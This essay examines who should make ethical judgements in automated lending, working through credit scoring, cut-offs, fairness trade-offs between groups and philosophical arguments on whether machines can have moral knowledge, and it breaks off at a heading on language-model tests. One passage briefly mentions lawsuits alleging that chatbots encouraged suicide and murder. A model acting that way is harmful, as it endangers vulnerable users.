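# Human-in-the-loop decision making: who should make the ethical judgements in automated lending and similar decisions

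## How a loan is decided and where ethical judgement enters

In human-in-the-loop decision making, a person takes part in, or can change, a decision that a computer system prepares or makes. A decision is automated when nobody has real influence on the individual case. Consumer lenders have long used both. A computer scores loan applicants, the lender approves or refuses many of them based on the score, and an employee looks at some of the rest.

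Many people think the employee must stay because people know what is ethical and machines do not, so a lender should use both and leave the moral judgement to the person. In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, quoted in American Banker's *Can AI Be Programmed to Make Fair Lending Decisions?*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote that a borrower facing even a prejudiced loan officer could at least try to "read his eyes and appeal to his humanity". *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. Some regulators are less convinced. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought it more important for firms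 to keep overall accountability.

The claim rests on several assumptions, and some could be true while others are false. Machines might lack moral knowledge, but people might lack it too, or have it and fail to use it after reviewing dozens of files in a day. Even if the employee knows something the machine does not, the two together may not decide better than the machine alone. Testing these assumptions first requires identifying which parts of a lending decision are ethical. Many of them arise outside the employee's review of individual files.

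### From application form to decision

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan to replace her car. She has a steady job and moderate debts. She missed two credit card payments eighteen months ago, when she was ill, but the application form has no place to mention the illness.

The bank begins by checking the applicant's data. The records behind a decision typically include the signed application, the borrower's verified identity and evidence of financial capacity, according to *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), a chapter of an examiners' manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor. Software now does some of this work. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes a system at the Canadian-American bank TD that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. Accuracy matters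 at this step because a false entry in a credit report produces a false score later.

The bank then applies fixed rules. For example, it may refuse anyone who has recently been bankrupt or whose debts exceed a set share of their income, whatever else is in their file. The car buyer passes these checks.

Then the bank computes her credit score, a number that ranks applicants by their estimated chance of repaying. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), another chapter of the same manual whose text dates from 2007, explains how modellers build one for credit cards. They take a sample of past cases, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applicants whom the bank refused. They look for answers on the form and entries in the credit report that separate the good accounts from the bad. Each answer then earns points, for example for five years with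 the same employer or a low level of debt, and the applicant's score is the sum.

Lenders have to choose what counts as a "bad" account, and their definitions differ. For ordinary borrowers, a common test is being 90 days late. Refused applicants pose a harder problem because they never had a loan, so modellers have to assume how they would have behaved. A bank therefore rarely finds out which of its refusals were mistaken, though it does see which approved loans go bad.

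A score by itself only ranks people. To get a default probability, the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay, the bank looks at what happened to earlier borrowers with the same score. In an FDIC example, a credit bureau's chart shows that 1 in 20 people with a certain score turn out bad, but at one bank 5 in 20 do, so that bank has to correct the chart before relying on it. If the car buyer's probability is 12 per cent, the bank expects about 12 of every 100 borrowers with records like hers to default.

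The bank compares this figure with its cut-off, the default probability above which it refuses a loan. Most large retail lenders also set aside a middle range for human review, according to *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another US bank supervisor. Their systems approve applications with high credit scores, reject those with low ones and send borderline cases to underwriters, the employees who assess credit risk. Bankers call this a "gray zone" strategy. At the German lenders studied in *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), borderline cases appear as a yellow light.

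If the car buyer lands in the gray zone, an underwriter can ask about the missed payments and hear about the illness. This is soft information, meaning facts about an applicant that are hard to put into a database. The system may also give a clear answer that looks wrong to the underwriter. A human decision that departs from the system's recommendation is called an override. Bankers call it a low-side override when an employee approves someone who failed the cut-off, and a high-side override when an employee refuses someone who passed.

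Supervisors regard overrides with some suspicion. The FDIC says that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off. The OCC says that loans approved below the cut-off often perform worse than loans above it, and that excessive overrides may be a sign of illegal discrimination. It also considers overrides useful because they can reveal that the model leaves out something important. The OCC suggests comparing the highest-scoring applicants approved by override below the cut-off with those who barely cleared it. In theory, the override group should perform better. If it performs worse, the employees' extra knowledge is probably of little use in predicting repayment.

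US law requires a lender that refuses an applicant to tell her specifically why, according to American Banker's article from about 2016. Tim Barber, then head of credit risk management at Huntington Bank, said in the article that the bank's automated decisions used only factors it could give a borrower as reasons. Too much debt, for example, is a reason a lender can put in a letter. European law goes further and restricts refusals in which no person has played a real part.

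### Rules, learned models and language models

"The machine" can refer to several different things, and the claim that it does not know what is ethical means something different for each.

Some systems consist of rules that people wrote by hand, such as refusing any applicant who has been bankrupt within the past three years. Züger and colleagues' interviewees described systems of this type, with rules that followed management's instructions. Such a system does not know what is ethical, any more than a speed limit sign does. This complaint is really about the people who wrote the rules, since whatever ethics the rules have came from them, or about the bluntness of rules.

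A learned model derives its weights from past loans. The simplest are statistical formulas such as logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability, much like the scorecards described above. Others combine many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no splits on the data. Around 2016 Barber was willing to automate decisions under strict rules but uncomfortable with machine learning, and Lending Club, an online lender, held a similar view. Opinion has shifted since then, and ten of the 13 banks in the European Central Bank's mid-2025 workshops used AI for credit scoring, according to its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that these were mainly decision-tree models and that no bank let its models continue learning after deployment, but caution against generalising from so small a sample.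 A much wider survey, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), puts credit risk modelling at 54 per cent, second only to fraud detection among the uses of AI for risk and compliance.

With a learned model, people still choose the data and the target, which is usually repayment, but they do not choose each pattern the model uses. The model may give weight to a fact that no one at the bank would have defended using, simply because it correlated with default in the past. A morally doubtful criterion can therefore enter the decision without anyone having chosen it, which cannot happen in quite the same way with a rule that someone had to write down.

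Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous quantities of human writing, including a great deal of moral argument. If asked whether it is fair to hold the car buyer's illness against her, a language model will give arguments on both sides. People disagree about whether this amounts to knowing anything, but it is at least a reasonable question to ask about a language model. None of the 13 European banks used generative AI, which includes language models, for credit scoring. They cited cost, development time and trustworthiness as reasons.

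Other lenders use such models closer to the decision. A digital bank in the Chinese province of Jiangsu told China Daily (2026) that large models read its nonstandard credit documents with over 97 per cent accuracy, and that a decision system based on a large model responds within milliseconds throughout the process, from before the loan to after it. These are the bank's own figures, and they do not show how much the model determines whether a loan is approved or refused. In business lending, PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes AI tools that score borrowers and draft the loan memos bankers read, often at banks that have not updated their rules to match. A banker who decides from such a memo is in the loop, but the AI tool has already selected the facts it presents.

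The human's role is defined just as loosely. The ECB found that, among the 13 banks, "human in the loop" sometimes meant only that an employee would explain the decision to a customer who asked. That employee cannot change the decision and so is outside the loop as defined here.

### What a default probability leaves open

The car buyer's 12 per cent is a prediction. Even if it is accurate, the bank can't use it alone to decide whether to lend to her, because the decision also depends on how good a repaid loan is, how bad a default is, and for whom.

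Take a bank that earns 100 on each loan repaid and loses 900 on each default. If *p* is the default probability, the expected profit on a loan is

100 × (1 − *p*) − 900 × *p* = 100 − 1,000*p*,

which is positive only when *p* is below 10 per cent. At 12 per cent the bank would lose 20 on an average loan, and it refuses her.

Suppose the bank also counts what the loan does for the borrower, and that someone who gets a car, keeps a job because of it and repays is better off by 50 after interest. The gain from a repaid loan rises to 150, while the loss from a default stays at 900. The cut-off becomes 150 ÷ (150 + 900), or 14.3 per cent, so the applicant gets the loan.

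But default hurts borrowers as well. It brings debt collectors and a damaged credit record, and perhaps the loss of the car. If the bank puts that harm at 600, the total harm from a default rises to 1,500. The cut-off falls to 150 ÷ (150 + 1,500), or 9.1 per cent, and she is refused again. So are applicants with a default risk between 9.1 and 10 per cent, whom a bank looking only at profit would have accepted.

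Neither the applicant nor the model changed from one calculation to the next. In general, the cut-off equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, and a more accurate model improves only the estimated probability of default that the bank compares with it. The bank could learn a good deal from research about how default affects people's lives, but not how much a borrower's distress should weigh against its own money.

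The example also shows that a promise to take borrowers' welfare into account does not settle whether a lender should lend more or less freely. With the benefit fixed at 50, a harm of 450 brings the cut-off back to 10 per cent. Concern for borrowers means lending more freely if the harm is smaller than 450 and refusing more applicants if it is larger. Two loan officers who both care about borrowers could therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about the car buyer, if they put different figures on the harm.

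In practice, lenders mostly leave the effects on borrowers out of the calculation. According to the FDIC, management sets the cut-off by comparing the revenue from extra approvals with the cost of the extra bad loans, and often considers marketing and customer service expenses too. These are all the bank's own revenue and expenses. One can defend leaving borrowers out, for instance on the ground that applicants are the best judges of their own interests, but that is a moral argument for setting the 50 and the 600 to zero.

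### Two groups and one score

A lender faces a further choice when it looks at how its refusals fall on different groups. Suppose a score sorts applicants into a low-risk band, where 10 per cent default, and a high-risk band, where 40 per cent do, and these rates are the same in groups A and B. The score then has calibration, meaning that applicants with the same estimated risk default at the same rate, whatever their group. (Bankers also use the word for correcting a score against actual defaults, as in the FDIC's example of the bureau chart.) Each group has 100 applicants, and the lender refuses everyone in the high-risk band.

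| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-band applicants, approved | 80 | 50 |
| High-band applicants, refused | 20 | 50 |
| Applicants who would repay | 72 + 12 = 84 | 45 + 30 = 75 |
| Of these, refused | 12 (14.3%) | 30 (40%) |
| Applicants who would default | 8 + 8 = 16 | 5 + 20 = 25 |
| Of these, approved | 8 (50%) | 5 (20%) |

A creditworthy member of group B is nearly three times as likely to be refused a loan as a creditworthy member of group A. Yet the lender applied the same cut-off to everyone, and the score was equally accurate for both groups in the sense that a score of 10 per cent or 40 per cent meant the same thing in each.

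The lender could even out the refusals by approving about 32 of group B's 50 high-band applicants while still refusing all 20 of group A's, but about 13 of those 32 would default. Or it could refuse 24 low-band applicants from group A, which would raise that group's figure to 40 per cent without helping anyone in group B. Either way, people with the same estimated risk would get different answers because of their group.

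Is there a cleverer score that avoids the choice? *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents a proof that, outside edge cases, there is not, so long as the groups' true repayment rates differ. The argument is short. Let *r* be the share of a group that would repay, *m* the share of its good borrowers whom the lender refuses, and *d* the share of its defaulters whom the lender approves. Among the people approved, the proportion who repay is

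*r*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*d*].

In the table, 90 per cent of those approved in each group repay. If *m* and *d* were also equal across the groups, only *r* could differ, and a group with a higher *r* would have a higher proportion of repayers among those approved. The figure could then not be 90 per cent for both groups. One exception is when the score is always right.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Vijaykumar, 2020) finds that calibration and equal error rates conflict less than this suggests. The proof that they conflict requires each group's approved applicants, taken as a whole, to repay at the same rate. With two bands, calibration guarantees this. With many bands, a score can be calibrated within every band while one group's approved applicants are, on average, somewhat safer than the other's, and equal error rates at a single cut-off are then sometimes achievable.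 Vijaykumar derives the exact conditions and, in an application to credit, reports higher profit and more loans to creditworthy people than a lender gets by leaving sensitive characteristics out of the model. But a lender must first decide that it wants equal error rates before looking for such a score, and that is not a statistical decision.

Calibration alone does not make a lender fair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) imagines a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood, where black and white applicants in the same zip code default at similar rates, but black applicants more often live in zip codes with high default rates. A score based only on zip code will be calibrated by race. But a bank that uses it will refuse creditworthy black applicants whom it would have approved had it considered their own finances, much as American banks did when they practised redlining,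 the now illegal refusal to lend in certain districts.

### The judgements someone has to make

Management sets the aim of the lending and the cut-off that serves it, and the profit motive does not always favour caution. Banks use scores for expected revenue as well as for risk, and the OCC points out that revenue scores generally rise with risk, because riskier borrowers bring in more interest and fees. A lender's riskiest borrowers can therefore be among its most attractive customers. An underwriter reviewing a single application has no say in how the bank weighs revenue against risk.

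Someone must also decide which facts about an applicant a lender may consider. The law settles only part of this. In the United States, Regulation B bars lenders from discriminating by race, religion, sex, marital status and several other characteristics, including income from public assistance. O'Neil objected to ZestFinance, an online lender that judged people partly by their punctuation and spelling, because these reflect schooling and an illiterate person can still pay bills. The company's founder had said that applicants who type their names in capitals are a much higher risk. Both could be right, because a fact can predict default and still be unfair to hold against someone.

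Deciding what fairness between groups requires is different from deciding whether the car buyer deserves a loan. It cannot be done one application at a time, because an error rate is measured across many decisions. An underwriter who treats each person in group B with courtesy and care will not see the 40 per cent unless somebody counts the errors across the group.

Exceptions for hardship do arise in individual cases, and most people who ask for a human to decide have these in mind. But the car buyer's illness can matter in two ways. It may show that her missed payments were a poor guide to whether she will repay, so that her real risk is nearer 6 per cent than 12. The underwriter has then made a better prediction, which a model with the same information might also have made. Or her risk may really be 12 per cent, and the underwriter may think that a person should not be penalised twice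 for having been ill. The exception is a moral judgement only in this second case, and the bank or its other customers will bear the cost.

The last question is whether the loan is good for her. US rules require a card issuer to consider whether a customer can afford the minimum payments, which is a much weaker test than whether the customer will be better off. In the worked example, the borrower gains 50 from a repaid loan and loses 600 from a default, so on average the loan helps only borrowers whose default probability is below 7.7 per cent. At 9 per cent, the bank expects to make 10 and the borrower to lose 8.5, but the loan still passes the 9.1 per cent cut-off because that cut-off is based on their combined gains and losses. A lender that refused such people for their own good would be overruling adults about their own affairs, and some of them need the car far more than the average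 gain of 50 suggests.

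## Whether a machine can know what is ethical: the philosophical arguments

People in finance tend to assert that machines lack ethics without arguing for it. Nicolas Economou, who runs the legal technology company H5, said in American Banker's *The AI body snatchers have already taken over* that machines have "no ability for empathy, no sense of right and wrong". One of his worries was credit scores, which people have no way to challenge. Wang, Mishra and Mishra go further in *Humans as Mitigators of Biases in Risk Prediction via Field Studies* (2022), calling equity and fairness "innately human conceptions" that change as societies change, and concluding that human experts should correct a lender's model.

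Their own experiment gives this claim little support. They trained a model on a public credit dataset and reduced it to four rules. At first the model gave favourable predictions only to applicants above the median age of 24. They turned the four rules into borrower profiles, and 48 loan underwriters rated each profile's credit risk from 1 to 5. The researchers gave more weight to underwriters who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait that psychologists associate with less stereotyping, and kept the two rules on which the underwriters and the model disagreed least. Young applicants then received favourable predictions at 80 per cent of the older applicants' rate. The model's chance of ranking a good borrower above a bad one fell only from 0.69 to 0.67.

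But the underwriters had only estimated risk, and nobody asked them what was fair. The researchers tested fairness with a formula they had chosen themselves. They do not report checking whether dropping two of the four rules in some other way would have worked as well. They also weighted the experts by personality because, as they point out, biases vary from person to person, so even they do not think that being human is enough.

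### Four things "knowing what is ethical" can mean

Suppose the underwriter approves the car buyer's loan because it would be wrong to penalise her for having been ill. Someone who says that the underwriter knows what is ethical, and that a machine would not, could have several abilities in mind.

Knowing what is ethical can mean several things. One is being able to state moral rules, for example that lenders should not punish people for bad luck. A bank's code of conduct contains such rules, and a language model can produce them on request. A second, harder ability is seeing which facts of a case matter, such as noticing that an applicant's illness bears on her missed payments and that her surname does not. A third is acting for the right reasons. An underwriter who approves a loan because the applicant deserves a fair hearing does this, while one who approves it to reach a sales target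 does not, even though the applicant gets the loan either way. The last is being answerable for the choice, which means that the applicant can properly demand a justification and blame the decision-maker if the justification is bad.

These abilities do not always occur together. A tired underwriter may overlook an applicant's illness and still be answerable for the refusal. A program might reliably pick out illness in applicants' files, yet it would make no sense to resent the program if it missed a case. Moral competence is the ability to reach acceptable moral judgements because of the considerations that matter, and not by imitation or luck. It takes more than reciting rules, but it does not obviously require being a suitable target for blame. Showing that a machine cannot be blamed therefore does not settle whether it can tell what is fair.

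### Correct decisions on an unacceptable basis

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was troubled to find that users thought it intelligent. He also knew banking. He had earlier designed the first computerised banking system, according to ben-Aaron (1985), in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes at length, accepts that computers may sometimes reach "correct" decisions in law or psychiatry, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". One can set out his argument like this:

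1. Some tasks, such as judging an offender or treating a patient, demand wisdom.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make a computer wise.
3. A correct answer that a computer reaches without wisdom rests on a basis people should not accept.
4. So people should not, for now, give computers these tasks.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. He argued instead that this intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs, because a computer learns about the world through experiences unlike a human being's.

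McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, saw nothing wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to regard themselves as objects, which he considered harmful even if their symptoms went away.

Weizenbaum's complaint about the bases of machine decisions has some force in lending, as in O'Neil's objection to scoring people on their spelling. But "always and necessarily" is too strong. A scorecard that refuses an applicant because her debts nearly equal her income relies on grounds any careful underwriter would accept. The objection therefore applies only to particular facts and models, and a lender can often meet it by choosing different facts or models. People also make correct decisions on bad grounds, as when an underwriter turns down a poor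 risk out of dislike for the applicant's accent. Weizenbaum himself complained that many surgeons, after years of practice, see patients as things to cut and sew.

### Whether moral judgement fits into rules

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post about their paper, lays out the first of their two arguments:

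1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can write moral judgement down as a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can write it down that way.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

They spend most of their effort arguing that no such list is possible, and distinguished philosophers support that claim. John McDowell argued in 1979 that anyone who mechanically followed a moral code, however subtle, would sooner or later get an answer that seemed wrong. For example, a bank that refuses everyone who was bankrupt within the past three years will sooner or later refuse somebody who went bankrupt because a business partner stole the money. Jonathan Dancy holds that moral judgement always responds to the particular case and does not work from general principles at all.

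The weak point is the assumption that machines must follow handwritten rules. Philosophical Disquisitions objected that a programmer can have a machine infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases. In 2015 this was mostly a future possibility, but today's language models are built this way, without anyone first writing out a complete moral code. So even if McDowell is right about morality, it no longer follows that every machine lacks judgement. His point still counts against handwritten rules, though a lender may reasonably prefer them anyway, since applicants can learn them in advance, and an underwriter who is free to make exceptions may make them for the wrong people.

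In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues from the theory of computation instead. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish. Passamonti concludes that nobody can guarantee that a machine which learns its moral principles from data will always reach a decision, and that without this guarantee it is not a moral agent. But Turing's result doesn't prevent programmers from writing particular programs that are certain to stop. A scorecard adds up a fixed number of points and stops, and a bank can set a time limit for anything more elaborate. People also sometimes fail to reach a decision, and we usually still consider them moral agents.

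Another reply to Purves and his colleagues is that machines do lack moral judgement, but that this does not settle whether they should make decisions. Purves and his colleagues distinguish mistakes about the facts, mistakes about what is right, and mistakes in carrying a decision out. They concede that machines may make fewer mistakes of the first and third kinds. In lending, an underwriter might misread the car buyer's income, give her illness too little weight, or approve the loan after someone else has bought the car. The blog post gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time, where it is hard to insist on using the soldier. For the same reason, a lender whose underwriters had excellent values but often misread files could treat applicants worse than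 a lender with a good scorecard.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and his colleagues answer with their second argument, that whoever decides matters of life and death should act for the right reasons. A machine does not act for reasons at all, they argue, so there is something wrong with letting it decide. Simpson (2024), who rejects the argument in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, explains that they mean it to hold even when a machine's moral decisions are as good as a person's. They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral considerations. Many people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy, however well they followed the rules.

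This argument compares machines with fairly good people. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) observes that real soldiers do not always act as they should. It argues that, as far as reasons for acting go, a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Troops would be preferable only if they were ideal.

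Neither position applies neatly to lending. We rarely expect a business to serve us from good motives, and an applicant has little to complain of if the underwriter approved her loan to earn a bonus. Refusing an applicant because of her race, however, wrongs her even if her debts would have led to a refusal anyway. A machine has no hatred to act on, but a score based on postcodes can treat applicants much as a prejudiced underwriter would, without anyone intending it. The absence of bad motives therefore protects applicants less than it seems to.

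The people who adopt an automated system do have reasons. A manager may adopt a scorecard to treat like cases alike, or to charge desperate borrowers more fees, and we can judge those motives. But when a refusal is fully automated, no one has a reason concerning that particular applicant. Whether she is entitled to a decision from someone who does is a question more about respect than about knowledge.

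### Remorse, relationships and the life behind a judgement

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father's organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, follows its suggestion, and sleeps soundly. Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. Nobody finds it shallow when Brian uses an app to work out the cost of paying off a mortgage, since anyone could do that sum for him. But the decision about Adam's father belongs to Adam, as will any remorse that follows.

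Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that a moral decision is always for a particular person to make, who could feel remorse over it, and that moral advice gets its weight partly from the life of the person who gives it. Machines have no such lives, and they lack the faces and bodies that let us distinguish real remorse from a show of it. Sparrow concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish and cannot make moral decisions.

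One reply is that a consideration can be sound whatever its source. If the app reminded Adam that his father had always dreaded being dependent on others, the reminder would be just as relevant coming from a phone. Sparrow accepts that machines, like books, can supply information that helps frame a dilemma, but denies that they can give the guidance people get from someone who has lived through something similar. Another reply is that engineers could build machines that respond properly to blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats this as a requirement for useful military robots, since they will sometimes make mistakes. Sparrow would say that no amount of output could show that the response was sincere. That seems right about remorse, but a lender mostly needs its system to be corrected after a mistake, which does not require sincerity.

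Estimating the car buyer's default probability is much more like Brian's sum than Adam's choice. Deciding whether to forgive her missed payments is closer to Adam's choice, and Sparrow holds that a system deciding whether to foreclose on a mortgage should ideally consider the effect on the owners. Yet the argument gives little support to the usual case for human underwriters. If moral authority comes from a person's life and character, an underwriter doesn't have it just by being human, and Sparrow denies that ethical expertise exists. On this account, the ethics of AI is the work of its designers or users, who are responsible for what it does. A bank could accept all of that and still automate its refusals, provided its managers took responsibility for them, although Sparrow adds that high enough stakes may be a strong reason not to use AI.

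DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, puts relationships where Sparrow puts remorse, and counts taking out a mortgage among the high-stakes decisions. The argument runs:

1. A high-stakes decision requires a person to combine the facts with moral considerations, such as what people owe one another.
2. People learn to do this through social life, in which they develop empathy and see how their conduct affects others.
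3. Machines cannot have such relationships.
4. So machines lack the moral knowledge that high-stakes decisions require.

DeVita draws the opposing argument from the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg, who considered which patient should receive a donated kidney. They propose surveying people about which features matter (age, health and time on the waiting list) and which do not (race, gender and religion). Developers would then remove the effects of bias from the answers and train a system on the corrected answers and explicit ethical rules. If such a system reliably matched the decisions of careful people, it is not clear why it would need relationships of its own.

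DeVita has two good answers. The first is that a survey measures what people think is right, which may not be what is right. The second is that people who agree on which features are relevant still disagree, legitimately, about how much each should count, for example whether overall health matters more than time spent waiting. But neither answer has much to do with relationships, because an underwriter with a loving family still has to decide how much a borrower's distress should count against the bank's losses.

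The premise about learning shows how people acquire moral knowledge, but not that this is the only way to acquire it. An underwriter who has never been seriously ill can learn from other people's accounts why payments missed during an illness differ from payments missed out of carelessness. DeVita also points to lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged suicide and murder. If the allegations are true, those systems failed terribly to respond to what mattered, which is a strong reason for caution about particular products. But terrible moral failures by people do not show that people in general lack moral knowledge, and the same reasoning applies to machines. DeVita also claims that the mixture of facts and values in such decisions is too complex to compute. This is partly a forecast about technology, and forecasts of this kind have a poor record.

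### The case for machine ethics

In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), the founders of a research programme called machine ethics defend the view that ethics is computable. Susan Leigh Anderson thinks it is a mistake to copy human values wholesale into machines, because people are prone to behave badly and "we can do better". The Andersons start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, which bind us unless a stronger duty outweighs them in the circumstances. They collect cases on which people agree, derive a principle from them for settling conflicts between duties, and have the machine use that principle to rank its options.

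A lender might try this with two duties, to respect an applicant's choice and to protect her from harm. Suppose everyone agrees that a bank should lend to a well-informed applicant whose expected harm from default is 30, and should refuse one whose expected harm is 120. The program looks for a principle that fits both cases, such as "respect her choice unless the expected harm exceeds some limit". The car buyer has a 12 per cent chance of default, which would cause her a harm of 600, so her expected harm is 0.12 × 600 = 72. Limits of 50 and 100 both fit the agreed cases, but she would be refused under the first and get the loan under the second. The agreed cases don't show which limit is right, and adding her case would not help, because people disagree about it.

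The method is still useful because it would make a bank consistently apply whichever limit it chose, and would show everyone exactly where the disagreement lay. The Andersons also aim for less than their critics sometimes suppose. They want to build what the philosopher James Moor called explicit ethical agents, which work from ethical principles, and not full ethical agents, whose autonomy we might have to respect. Sparrow's argument about remorse does not rule that out. But Michael Anderson doubts that anyone can guarantee ethical behaviour from deep learning systems, the large neural networks behind language models, because they are black boxes trained on data that nobody has vetted.

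Another approach judges a system by how well it responds to reasons, regardless of how it works inside. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom DeVita quotes, writes of "responding to ethically relevant features". One can test for this by changing one fact of a case at a time. If the car buyer missed her payments because of gambling and not illness, a competent judge's view of her case should probably change. It should not change if she has a different surname or tells the same story in clumsier English. A scorecard with no box for illness fails the first of these tests because it can't distinguish the two cases. Experiments are needed to find out how well language models and underwriters do.

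A critic can object that a system may pass by imitating people who respond to reasons. This is a fair worry about a few familiar cases, which could have been in the training data, but it becomes less persuasive as the cases become more varied and less like that data. At some point, a system that consistently picks out the right considerations has the part of moral competence that a lender would use, even if it feels nothing.

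### Whether people know

People who claim that machines cannot know what is ethical seldom argue for the other part of their claim, that people do know. People know many moral truths, and any loan officer knows that it is wrong to lie to a borrower about the interest rate. But lenders do not need a human in the loop for that, because nobody disputes it and they can make it a rule. They need one for the cases that rules settle badly, and those are the cases on which people disagree.

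Suppose one underwriter thinks refusing the car buyer would be unjust, and an equally experienced colleague thinks approving her would be unfair to customers who kept up their payments while ill. At least one of them does not know the right answer, and neither does if there isn't one. The bank therefore cannot assume a decision is right just because a person made it. One underwriter may be wiser and know the right answer, but the bank would need some way of telling which.

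Sparrow warns against training a machine to follow majority opinion on ethics, citing the history of slavery, when majorities were badly wrong. The same objection applies to trusting an underwriter's decision because most people would agree with it. Weizenbaum had more faith in ordinary people and thought they needed no experts to guide them on moral questions. He may have been right about decisions in their own lives, but an underwriter makes decisions that affect other people's lives.

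Disagreement over values explains only part of the variation between people. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that judges and prosecutors apply sentencing guidelines differently to nonwhite defendants. These officials share the same guidelines and are answerable for their decisions, and most would say that race should make no difference, but the defendant's race apparently affects what they do. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, defending autonomous weapons, argues that we have to take people as we find them, "biases and all", whereas we could make robots into unbiased enforcers of the law. That is optimistic about robots, because models learn from records of what biased people did. It also assumes that the law is worth enforcing, which is a moral judgement that consistent enforcement can't settle.

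A defender of human judgement can answer that people can know what is ethical and still make mistakes, just as doctors know a great deal of medicine and still misdiagnose. People can also notice that they were wrong, feel ashamed and change, and a colleague can argue with them. These points are true, and they are a good reason to have people review how a lender treats its customers. But this answer shifts the argument from what people are capable of to how often they succeed under working conditions, and philosophy cannot settle that.

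A lender can automate decisions and still base them on human ethics. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, distinguishes original decisions, which set the aims and rules, from derivative ones, which apply them. A hospital that writes guidelines for its emergency department makes an original decision. A nurse who follows them and gives a young woman with chest pain low priority makes a derivative one. If the woman has a heart attack because the guidelines were flawed, whoever wrote them is to blame. Alrawashdeh would let computers make derivative decisions but not original ones, because a computer is never answerable for what it decides.

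People make original decisions of this sort when they design a credit score, from defining a bad account to setting the cut-off. A refusal that follows from those choices reflects human ethics, good or bad, even if no underwriter is involved. The distinction is less clear for learned models, since nobody chose each pattern they use, and for underwriters, who partly apply the bank's policy and partly make their own when they allow an exception for hardship. Still, it suggests that someone looking for the ethics in a loan refusal should start with the people who set the policy.

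### From weapons to loans

Much of this literature concerns killing, and some of its arguments depend on that. The argument from right reasons draws on just war theory, which concerns when and how people may fight and requires combatants to be moral agents acting with the right intentions. No comparable tradition imposes that requirement on commercial lenders. Even for war, the case is difficult to make. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have had trouble explaining why it matters morally whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing. As their title suggests, they turn to the moral standing that opposing soldiers share. Whether or not that argument succeeds for war, it does not apply to lending, because a bank and its applicant are not enemies with an equal right to kill each other.

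Purves and his colleagues also hoped to find objections to autonomous weapons that would not apply to driverless cars, which most people welcome. Cars can kill, and a refused loan normally does not. But a driverless car harms someone when something has gone wrong, whereas a scoring system, like a weapon, singles out particular people for bad treatment even when it is working as intended. It seems reasonable for those people to want to know why.

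The difference in stakes matters most when weighing a moral worry against better results. A person killed by a weapon cannot appeal, but the car buyer can ask for a review, correct an error in her file or apply to another bank. A lender that discovers a pattern of unfair refusals can also contact the people it turned away. These remedies weaken the case for requiring a wise human at the moment of every refusal. They weaken it less if the decision is to take away her home, or if every bank uses a similar score and so gives her the same answer.

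Weizenbaum's demand for acceptable bases, McDowell's warning about rules and DeVita's question of how to weigh competing considerations all apply to an ordinary loan refusal. A bank can respond to each of them by leaving out facts it should not use, allowing exceptions and stating openly whose losses it counts. Sparrow's and Alrawashdeh's point about answerability also applies. It requires that some person take responsibility for the refusal, but that person may be the manager who set the cut-off and never saw the file.

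## Tests of moral judgement in language models

A credit score comes without reasons, so researchers can examine its ethics only by looking at whom lenders refuse because of it. With a language model, they can also ask why the car buyer's illness matters, compare the answer with a philosopher's, then change a fact and see whether the answer changes too. Such tests make part of the philosophical dispute measurable, but none can settle whether acting for reasons requires a mind.

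### Ratings of moral advice

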